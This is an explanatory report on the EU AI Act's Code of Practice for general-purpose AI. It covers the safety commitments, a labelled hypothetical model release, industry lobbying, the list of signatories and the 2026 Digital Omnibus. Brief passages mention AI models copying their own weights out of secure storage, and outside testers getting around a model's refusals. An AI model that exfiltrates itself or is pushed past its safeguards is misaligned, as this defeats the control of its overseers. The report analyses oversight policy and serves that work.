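Commitment 6 requires companies to protect their models from theft. The defences must be designed to stop insiders and an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. A company does not need this protection for a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

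Commitment 7 requires a company to give the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the company justifies its decision to release the model, names the conditions under which the justification would fail, and describes how it intends the model to behave. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials don't have to rely only on the company's summary. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

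Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk among four roles. A company can meet it with the following arrangement:

- a board committee oversees risk management
- the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks their work creates
- another executive, with no responsibility for that work, supports and monitors them
- internal auditors or a similar body check whether the whole system works.

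Commitment 9 requires companies to report serious incidents. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm, and it runs from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to the incident.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
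| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage, which is one of the events that worry frontier-risk experts most.

Under Commitment 10, companies keep detailed technical records for at least ten years after release and give them to the AI Office on request. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers in the systemic-risk tier. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

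### An example: one model and the risk of cyberattacks

Suppose a company plans to release Alder, its first model in the systemic-risk tier, on Monday 6 September 2027. On 1 March it commits enough compute to take Alder past 10^25 FLOPs. It now knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It does so on 15 March and then has until 12 April to finalise its framework.

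For cyber offence, the company defines three tiers:

1. The model can help a beginner carry out known attacks.
2. It can find and exploit new security flaws with an expert's guidance.
3. It can attack well-protected networks from start to finish without human help.

To make the third tier measurable, the company decides that a model reaches it if it succeeds in 20 of 100 simulated attacks. As a safety margin, the company will apply the third tier's safeguards to any model that succeeds in 10. These figures are invented. The chapter contains no equivalent, so another company could choose a limit of 40.

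The company also writes a scenario in which criminals with little expertise use Alder to break into an electricity company. During training, it runs short automated tests each time the compute doubles. When the scores rise faster than expected in June, it brings the full assessment forward.

In July the company's staff and an outside organisation test a version of Alder without safeguards. They have at least 20 business days, the period the drafters consider appropriate for most tests. Alder succeeds in 14 of the 100 attacks, which is below the limit for the third tier but within the safety margin. The company rates a major attack as "likely" if it releases this version, a level of risk that is unacceptable under its framework.

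The company therefore trains Alder to refuse most requests for help with attacks, monitors suspicious accounts and reserves the strongest cyber abilities for vetted security firms. The outside testers find a way around the refusals. The company fixes the problem, repeats the assessment and now rates a major attack as "unlikely". It decides the remaining risk is acceptable and releases Alder.

| Date | What the company does | What it sends to the AI Office |
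|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Reports that Alder will cross the compute threshold | Notification |
| 12 April | Finalises its framework | A full copy within five business days |
| April to June | Runs short tests during training | Nothing routinely |
| July and August | Completes the full assessment and adds safeguards | Nothing routinely |
| 6 September | Releases Alder | The Model Report, or an interim version with the full report by 27 September |
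| 10 January 2028 | Learns that criminals used Alder to break into an electricity company | An initial incident report by 15 January |
| 12 February | Continues its investigation | An intermediate report |
| 1 March | Resolves the incident | A final report by 30 April |
| 6 March | Reassesses Alder, unless the incident has already led it to do so | An updated Model Report |
| 6 September | Completes its yearly review of the framework | Any changes within five business days |

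If the break-in had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the electricity supply, the initial report would have been due by 12 January.

In a similar case in September 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which required stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

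### Where the requirements came from

The chapter draws most directly on AI companies' own safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish such policies, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve. They typically named dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and described the safeguards a company would apply once a threshold was reached. The framework that the chapter requires has the same basic design. The Model Report it requires builds on "system cards", in which some companies already published test results.

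The evaluation organisation METR (2025) published a template for such a framework in August 2025. The template draws mainly on the chapter, but also on elements common to existing company policies, and the two sources fitted easily into one document.

The sequence of identifying, analysing and reducing a risk is much older than AI policy. Campos (2025), who runs the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, points out in *The EU Code of Practice* that industries as different as aviation, chemicals and nuclear power all arrived at similar steps. He traces Commitment 8's division of responsibility to the "three lines of defence" model, in which different people take risks as managers, monitor those risks as staff, and check both groups as auditors. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) also finds that this commitment reflects best practice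 in other safety-critical industries.

Research by the drafters and people close to them is a third source. The July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed assessing risks before release, letting outsiders scrutinise models, basing release decisions on the results and monitoring models afterwards. The chapter, which Anderljung helped to write, includes all four ideas. It also refers companies to a report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing AI models. Campos considers the chapter's minimum protection against theft essentially the same as the report's "security level three".

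Some other similar publications came too late to be the original source of the code's requirements. The AI Governance Initiative (2025), the Oxford group where vice-chair Marta Ziosi works, argued in June 2025 that risk tiers provide clear points for taking stronger precautions, but it was partly commenting on a draft of the code that already required them. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62 and 87 percent of respondents, depending on the type of risk, thought independent audits before release would be effective. The survey appeared a month after the first draft, so it may have strengthened the case for outside evaluation but did not introduce it.

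The chapter therefore passes the textual-match test better than the Act's compute threshold does. Its main devices appeared in earlier work by frontier-risk experts, one of whom was a drafter. But the companies had already adopted several of these devices voluntarily, and any competent risk-management specialist would probably have suggested some of the others. These sources also overlap. SaferAI, for example, helped write the safety policy of G42, one of the twelve companies. The drafters' influence is clearest in the requirements that go beyond existing company practice.

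### What went beyond existing practice

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices" (CSET, 2025). It thought almost all companies had left acceptable risk undefined, which let them wait until they were about to release a model to decide how much risk to impose on society.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI reaches a similar conclusion in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Companies usually compared test results with capability thresholds, but the chapter also requires them to estimate the probability and severity of actual harm. Papadatos had commented on the drafts, so he was not a detached observer, but CSET's assessment supports his main points.

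| Subject | Common practice before the chapter | What the chapter added |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of risks | Each company chose its own | Four risks that every signatory must examine |
| Testing | Leading companies tested their models, but sometimes published results well after release | A full assessment before release, normally with outside evaluators |
| Analysis | Comparison of capabilities with thresholds | Scenarios and estimates of probability and severity |
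| Acceptable risk | Vague or undefined | Criteria defined in advance, and a duty not to proceed if the risk is too high |
| Responsibility | Rarely described in detail | Four separate responsibilities |
| Incidents | Little systematic reporting | Reports to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days |

Outside evaluators have little bargaining power when their access depends on a company's goodwill. Campos thought they might avoid criticising the company for fear of losing that access. The chapter reduces this pressure by normally requiring outside tests, although the company still chooses the evaluator.

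The access that companies voluntarily give evaluators can vary widely. In 2026, Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, but days later promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena (2026) cites this as an example of how much depends on a company's discretion in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. That November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These programmes may give evaluators closer access than the chapter guarantees, but a company can end them whenever it likes.

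The rules on responsibility surprised Campos most, because few companies had anything comparable. He was disappointed that the final text contained only weak protection for whistleblowers.

### How companies' documents compare

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have improved considerably by adopting what others already did.

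The chapter covers several of the areas where companies scored lowest. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. None had a proper process for discovering new kinds of risk. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail.

These scores do not measure compliance with the code. The criteria resemble some of the code's provisions but come from a more demanding framework. SaferAI, where all the study's authors worked, had helped develop that framework. The study also assessed published promises, so a company with good internal practices and a short policy would have scored badly. Some of the policies were older than the final code. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how much the chapter asked companies to change than of whether they later did so.

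Some companies had not published a policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the chapter's rules on acceptable risk, covers eight companies but lists no policy for three of them, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Stelling and colleagues write that six companies, including Mistral, had promised a policy in Seoul but not published one.

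Since then, the leading companies have written documents specifically for the new laws. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a framework that explains how its practices align with the code and with California's law. The framework still builds on OpenAI's earlier safety policy, so it may partly describe existing practice in the code's terms. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much has changed, because the most detailed evidence is in reports that only the AI Office receives.

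Even companies that want to comply may not know exactly what the chapter requires. The Commission-published report of October 2026 covers only Commitment 8 and focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification. It sets priorities for companies and provides a detailed checklist, which should help but appeared more than a year after the duties began to apply.

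### Should companies decide how much risk is acceptable?

Companies still choose their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers contrasts this with American aviation rules, which set a limit of fewer than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours that airlines and aircraft manufacturers cannot change. Papadatos accepts that regulators could not yet set equivalent limits for every AI risk, because methods for managing those risks are too new.

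A company can update its framework at any time, so CSET is too optimistic when it argues that defining the criteria in advance at least stops companies from adjusting them just before a release. Campos describes how Anthropic removed protection against insider threats from one of its security standards in May 2025, about ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its assessment of the risk. Campos suspected that the standard had also been too difficult to meet in time.

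The chapter would have made that change harder, since its security rules require protection against insiders. The company would have to give the AI Office its reasons for other changes. It could still weaken a tier shortly before a release, but doing so would leave a record.

Martino Lena objects that companies also decide what counts as an adequate explanation. For example, when OpenAI tested Astra's dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that Astra could have done what it refused to do. The choice was cautious, but it was a judgement about which kind of error to prefer, and OpenAI did not distinguish it from a purely technical decision in the system card. She wants the next version of the code to include a public list of the points where companies make such judgements. Companies would have to explain each judgement but could still decide for themselves.

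Her proposal would make companies easier to compare, but the AI Office could start comparing them without it. It already receives every signatory's full framework, so it can see whether one company accepts far more risk than the others and ask why. This may be the most practical way to develop common limits until the science is good enough to set them directly.

### What the AI Office and the public cannot see in time

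A company can wait until the day it releases a model to send the AI Office its Model Report. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later. In the Alder example, people could have been using the model for three weeks before officials saw the complete test results.

The argument for this timing is that the Act does not require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. The office also gets some information earlier, from the notification and the framework. If the full report is late, the interim version must still explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. These arguments are reasonable for a model on the company's own servers, which it can restrict or withdraw if the report reveals a problem, but much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the company cannot recall the copies.

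The public sees even less. AI Frontiers welcomed the duty to publish summaries, but CSET noted, more accurately, that the duty applies only under limited conditions. Stelling and colleagues explain that California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Publication lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If a company failed to send a similar document under the EU code, the AI Office might be the only outsider to know.

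The chapter also does not cover models that a company keeps for its own research, since the Act excludes them and the drafters could not change that. AI Frontiers calls this a crucial gap in addressing loss of control, because a developer might use its most advanced model internally for AI research.

The gap is smaller for models that will eventually reach the market. A signatory must test such a model during development, protect it against theft and stop developing it if the risks become unacceptable. The signatory's Model Report must describe how it uses the model to develop or evaluate other models. But these duties apply only if the signatory plans to release the model. California's law requires developers' frameworks to address internal use, which suggests that the EU could do the same if it amended the Act.

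## Company and government pressure on the Code, and who signed

The Code of Practice was voluntary, so companies could threaten not to sign it, and Meta did so in early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati describe Meta's February announcement as a plain refusal, made months before the final text existed. Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part.

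The political climate favoured the companies. The new European Commission wanted to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive, and had dropped a planned directive that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. At an AI summit in Paris in February, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. Meta and Google had criticised the code a week before the summit, where Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that it would not create "any extra burden".

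The same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined large American technology companies. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission. According to a Bloomberg report cited in the Corporate Europe Observatory investigation, the mission called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the Commission confirmed receiving the letter. In 2022, by contrast, the US government had mainly argued about which companies should carry which duties.

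### The companies' case

Companies also lobbied national governments, whose representatives on the AI Board would have to judge the code. Germany's public lobbying register lists six papers on the AI Act that Microsoft sent to the economy ministry between December 2024 and June 2025 (Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025)). They include the submission in which Microsoft complained about counting discarded synthetic data towards the compute threshold.

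Microsoft's most detailed paper on the code is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which the company sent on 8 April. It proposed a specific amendment for nearly every complaint, so readers can check which amendments succeeded. Another industry paper in the register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, covers the second draft and is more sweeping. It called some of the proposed rules "possibly dangerous".

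Both papers argued that the code went beyond the Act. The industry summary said the drafters had revived ideas that the negotiators had debated and rejected. Microsoft gave examples. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the third draft also called for information on "near-misses", in which such an incident almost happened. Under the Act, companies disclose how much compute they used to develop a model, but the draft also called for how much the model needs to run. Some of the Act's negotiators complained instead that the code left out risks the law covered.

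Compulsory outside testing was one of the main grievances. Microsoft pointed out that recital 114 of the Act mentions both internal and external testing, and concluded that each company could choose. It also argued that few outsiders were qualified to assess these models and that there were no agreed standards for judging their work. The industry summary cited the risk of bottlenecks and of exposing intellectual property. According to the drafters' notes to the second draft, some companies worried that testing before release would become a form of licensing.

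Recital 114 is less decisive than Microsoft suggested. It refers to external testing "as appropriate", and the drafters thought a code could specify when it was appropriate. The shortage of evaluators was a more serious problem, but it was partly a result of having no requirement, since few people will set up a testing organisation if no company has to hire one. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank on technology policy, argued that a firm requirement would give new evaluators the certainty they needed to enter the market.

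The companies' third argument concerned trade secrets. The drafts asked for details such as the number of parameters, the methods used to make synthetic data and how a model's design departed from the standard one. Microsoft wanted to report the amount of training data as a range instead of a precise figure. The industry summary warned that details of training infrastructure could help attackers. These objections were stronger for information that would become public or go to outside evaluators than for information sent to the AI Office, which the Act requires to keep such material confidential.

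Companies also objected to the amount of work. Microsoft said nine of the sixteen commitments for the systemic-risk tier covered overlapping questions about assessing risks and deciding how to respond. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and thought its reporting duties were still too heavy. The drafters accepted at least part of this criticism, since the final version has ten commitments for that tier.

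The complaint about late guidance was largely justified. When the final code came out on 10 July, the Commission had still not published its guidelines on which companies the rules covered, as IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, noted at the time. The guidelines followed about a week later, roughly two weeks before the duties began to apply. The delay was a real difficulty for companies that adapt other developers' models, but it mattered less to companies such as Meta and Google, which had known the compute threshold since 2024.

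### The investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl

The two campaign groups published their investigation at the end of April. They drew on interviews with participants and on papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. They concluded that large technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the code.

Their main evidence of unequal access was the provider workshops. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American, while about 350 other organisations could not attend. Google had complained of the opposite problem in a private meeting with the Commission in January, saying that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Both descriptions could be accurate, because developers were a small minority in the full meetings but the workshops were open only to them.

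Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept, because the provider workshops were a separate channel. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier.

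The groups' evidence that access changed the text is strongest on discrimination and copyright. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change, although the drafters gave their own legal reasons. The two companies also objected to rules on checking whether other people's datasets complied with copyright law. In the third draft, companies only had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

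The same thing did not necessarily happen throughout the Safety and Security chapter. One interviewee from an AI governance non-profit said that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In a paper for the Swedish ministry responsible for AI, BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The investigation also appeared ten weeks before the final text, so it could not show which of the companies' gains would last.

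### How five safety duties changed

The drafts themselves are better evidence. In notes to the second and third drafts, the drafters explained many of their changes and sometimes said whose complaint they were answering. The table's final column shows whose demands the overall change most resembles, but this resemblance does not prove that those groups caused the change.

| Duty | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Closest to the demands of |
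|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Required if the company could not show that its model added no new risk, or lacked the expertise to assess it | Required for every systemic risk, unless the model was as safe as an existing one | Required, with exceptions for similarly safe models and failed searches for an evaluator | Supporters of outside testing |
| Protection of whistleblowers | A commitment to confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation | A shorter commitment not to retaliate | Part of a measure on "healthy risk culture" | Unclear |
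| Adequacy assessments | At least every six months, with a separate check after release | A yearly review of the framework and an early assessment of each new model | A yearly review of the framework | Companies |
| Public information | Frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions | The same documents or summaries, only where necessary | Summaries, only where necessary | Companies |
| Performance indicators | Suggested for many commitments | None | None | Companies |

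The rules on **external evaluation** became stricter after the second draft, even though companies wanted it to be voluntary. Under that draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, a company could avoid outside assessment by providing sufficient evidence that its model posed no additional risk. The third draft narrowed this exemption by requiring that a model have no new capabilities, higher scores on relevant tests or new ways of causing systemic harm to count as similarly safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the safeguards as a whole had become "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed this change because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

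Industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Microsoft again asked for them to be optional, but the drafters refused. The final rule is closer to interface's proposal to require testing unless a company could not find a qualified evaluator within four weeks.

Companies won some protection. The third draft let them reject an evaluator who would not keep commercial information confidential. That draft had also called for broader risk assessments by outsiders, while the final rule concentrates on testing the model. Access after release also improved in some ways. The second draft had suggested that researchers wait 60 days before publishing their findings, but the final text normally limits the delay to 30 business days, or about six weeks. It also gives evaluators access to the step-by-step reasoning that some models write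 out before answering, which the third draft had not mentioned.

**Protection of whistleblowers** became weaker in both revisions. The second draft repeated the main duties in the EU's whistleblower directive, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and responding within three months. Some participants worried that this summary might conflict with the directive itself, so the drafters moved the details to a possible recital in the European Commission document of March 2025. They kept the companies' promise not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks, and extended it to companies with fewer than 50 employees.

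In the final text, non-retaliation is only one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. Neither Microsoft's paper nor the industry summary asked for this, though it looks like a concession to companies. Small businesses and civil-society groups had wanted the code to mention the directive. The drafters also seem to have been unhappy with the result. In their July statement on the European Commission page for the chapter, they cited the "limitations of current legal protections" and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for whistleblowers. The directive still binds companies regardless of what the code says.

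**Adequacy assessments** are the closest match with Microsoft's demands. The third draft gave a company four weeks after notifying the AI Office of a systemic-risk model to assess whether its framework was adequate for that model. The assessment had to include forecasts of what the model could do, the company's plans for tests and safeguards, and any serious risks that might arise during development, such as the model making the company's own researchers five times as productive.

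Microsoft argued that most companies would have to write this assessment before they had finished training, so it would be incomplete and misleading. It asked the drafters to delete it and move the useful parts to the framework and the Model Report. The final text largely follows that suggestion. However, the drafters had already said in March that they expected to simplify the commitment further, so they may have been inclined to make the change anyway.

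The drafters kept some adequacy assessments. A company must still review its framework every year, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. In the final text, the drafters also restored a check on whether the company has followed its framework, which the third draft had largely removed. The main loss was the early assessment of each model, which would have given the AI Office information about a dangerous model well before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted to strengthen this kind of early information-sharing.

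The drafters openly explained why they reduced the **public information** required of companies. They eased the rules in the second draft because companies found publishing Model Reports too burdensome and thought it went beyond the Act. In the third, they limited publication to cases where it was necessary for assessing and reducing risk, "to better align with the AI Act". Publishing such documents was already common in the industry, as the drafters acknowledged in the same note, but a formal commitment would have made it harder for companies to stop.

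**Performance indicators** were measurable signs that a company was keeping a commitment. One proposed indicator was giving outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. According to the industry summary, such indicators created "perverse incentives" and distracted companies from making models safe. The drafters removed them all in March and told participants not to expect any in the final code. This weakened the code less than the number of deleted indicators suggests, because the drafters had never intended them to be compulsory and some of the content survived in the measures themselves, such as the separate responsibilities for managing and checking risk.

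Companies failed to get several other things they wanted. Microsoft asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the mandatory list because it depends heavily on how a company builds a model into a product, but the drafters kept it. Companies must still consider near misses when they identify risks and review their frameworks. In the third draft, the drafters also lengthened the period for keeping records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36, after participants complained that a year was too short.

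The companies had more success with the timing of the Model Report. The second draft encouraged them to send it to the AI Office two weeks before release but did not require this, because the companies feared an earlier deadline would amount to an approval system. The final text lets companies submit some reports up to three weeks after release.

Overall, companies reduced the amount they had to write, publish and send in advance, but the duties to test models with outside help and to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable remained. BSA (2025), the software trade association that had opposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, welcomed the final code's protection of trade secrets and its "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act".

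The American letter explains little of this, because the drafters had already dropped the performance indicators, limited publication and weakened the whistleblower rules by 11 March, more than a month before the letter. It could have contributed to the later changes, including the loss of the early assessment for each model. But in the same final revision, the drafters kept outside testing and strengthened provisions on fundamental rights.

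### The calls for a pause

As the August deadline approached, opponents turned from the code's content to the Act's timetable. In June, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause in the EU's AI rules. BusinessEurope had lobbied his government about the code, though it is unclear whether this affected his position. On 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year delay to the duties for both general-purpose AI models and high-risk uses.

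The companies could argue that nobody should have to follow rules before knowing how the regulator will interpret them. That argument justified a short delay more than a two-year one, because the code and the guidelines were only weeks away. A two-year delay would also have let developers release several generations of more capable models before these duties applied in the EU.

According to IAPP, the Commission said it would not delay enforcement at that time. A delay would also have been difficult, because the Act itself set the starting date and only a month remained to pass new legislation changing it. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August. The campaign for more time eventually succeeded for many of the Act's other duties, which the later Digital Omnibus postponed.

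### Who signed, and why

According to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025), the Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August, together with its own and the AI Board's approval of the code. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

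Meta refused to sign any of the three chapters, though it still had to comply with the Act. It said the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Its position had not changed since February, despite the changes in the third draft and the final text.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company signed. The chapter that frontier-risk researchers had mostly written was therefore acceptable to a company that rejected the rules on copyright and transparency. This fits the interviewee's remark that companies had fought hardest over copyright. It may also mean that the chapter asked for less than its critics wanted, though it went well beyond what most companies were doing.

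In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories a lower administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Another Commission page says signatories also benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they have taken. A company with a good record could reasonably expect fewer questions, but the Commission did not promise to accept its safety decisions or stop scrutinizing it.

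Nemitz and Oueslati thought that a company that refused to follow the code would need to do extensive work to prove compliance in another way. They also argued that American courts might treat the refusal as evidence of negligence if one of the company's models later caused harm. That argument was speculative, but a company's lawyers would have had to consider it. Signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently, and through it they can regularly discuss how to interpret the code with the regulator.

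These incentives worked only because the duties behind the code were binding. If France, Germany and Italy had succeeded in 2023, a company that disliked the code would have risked little by ignoring it.

Mistral signed the code even though it had opposed binding rules in 2023 and had asked for a pause only weeks before the code took effect. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier in 2025 that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. This suggests Mistral's opposition had softened, but signing was also the simplest way to comply with a law it could no longer prevent. The final chapter offered smaller companies simpler reporting and support with outside evaluation, which would help Mistral more than its American rivals if it qualified.

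The Commission needed signatures too. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies demand changes in return for signing. They pointed out that the Commission could make the Code generally valid across the EU even if no large company had signed. That would have reduced the companies' leverage, but adopting strict rules without their cooperation would have worsened the dispute with Washington.

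The list of signatories on the European Commission's website has shrunk since August 2025 from 28 companies to 21, not counting xAI, which appears separately because it signed only one chapter. Eight little-known organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has been added. The Commission gives no reason there for the changes. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and all the large American signatories remain, and Meta is still absent.

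## Amendment and first enforcement of the rules, 2025–2026

The European companies that asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause got much of what they wanted a year later, but only for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission proposed an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

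### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The negotiators had little time, because the duties for many high-risk uses would begin on 2 August 2026 unless they agreed on a new date. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Parliament and the Council reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, a week later than planned. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the result the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

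| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
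| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) attribute the delay mainly to late preparations. Technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking compliance. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

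Much of the bargaining was about industrial products. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted to free industrial AI from what he called a "regulatory straightjacket". Under the deal, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery where it overlaps with the EU's machinery law, but the Commission can add safety requirements for AI there. DigitalEurope wanted similar relief for medical devices. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology trade group, called the postponement of the high-risk rules the "bare minimum".

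The delay was a bigger setback for rights groups than for frontier-risk experts, because it affects the uses of AI that rights groups had campaigned about for years. The consumer organisation BEUC complained that the deal "rolls back key consumer protections". These groups gained a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts this as two bans. The negotiators also kept a duty to register systems that operate in a high-risk area but that their providers consider harmless. The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that the Commission had wanted to drop this duty.

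### Why the rules for general-purpose models survived

The amendment appears not to have changed the main content of Articles 51 to 56, including the compute threshold. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) begins with four main changes: the delays, the new bans, wider permission to use personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. None of them reduces the duties of model providers. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an unofficial website, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, and the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Within a month of the amendment, the AI Office was asking companies how they met their Article 55 duties, so it evidently considered those duties unchanged.

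One amendment lets model developers process sensitive personal data, such as a person's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act had previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The change could make discrimination easier to investigate, which matters because the Code of Practice leaves companies to decide whether discrimination by their models is a systemic risk.

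The lawmakers' reason for delaying the high-risk rules did not apply to general-purpose models. Providers had a code to follow from July 2025, and they answered to the AI Office instead of to national authorities that did not yet exist. By the May deal, the duties had applied for nine months and most of the large Western developers had signed the code. A postponement would have suspended rules they had already promised to follow.

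National interests had also changed since 2023, when Germany helped to lead the opposition to binding rules for models. In 2026 Germany was mainly defending manufacturers, which use AI in their machines but rarely train a model anywhere near the compute threshold. The Council gave its final approval in June, and the first of that summer's security incidents at AI companies became public in July, so the incidents cannot explain the outcome.

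There is little sign that frontier-risk experts had to campaign for the chapter during these negotiations, as they had in November 2023. Their main contribution probably came earlier, when those who drafted the code finished it before the duties began. The standards bodies were late with the standards for high-risk systems, and if the code had been equally late, model developers could have asked for a delay on the same grounds. The AI Office deserves part of the credit because it let the chairs write the code without everyone's agreement.

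### The AI Office's new powers

The Omnibus also widened the range of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under the original Act, the office supervised a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the model behind it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It now also does so if two companies in the same corporate group developed them, so a group cannot avoid the office's supervision by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries.

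The Commission also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, where it already enforces the Digital Services Act. National authorities remain responsible for some specialised sectors and for most companies that use a system someone else developed.

The powers over the models themselves come from the original Act, which gave providers a year to adapt before the Commission could use them.

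| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
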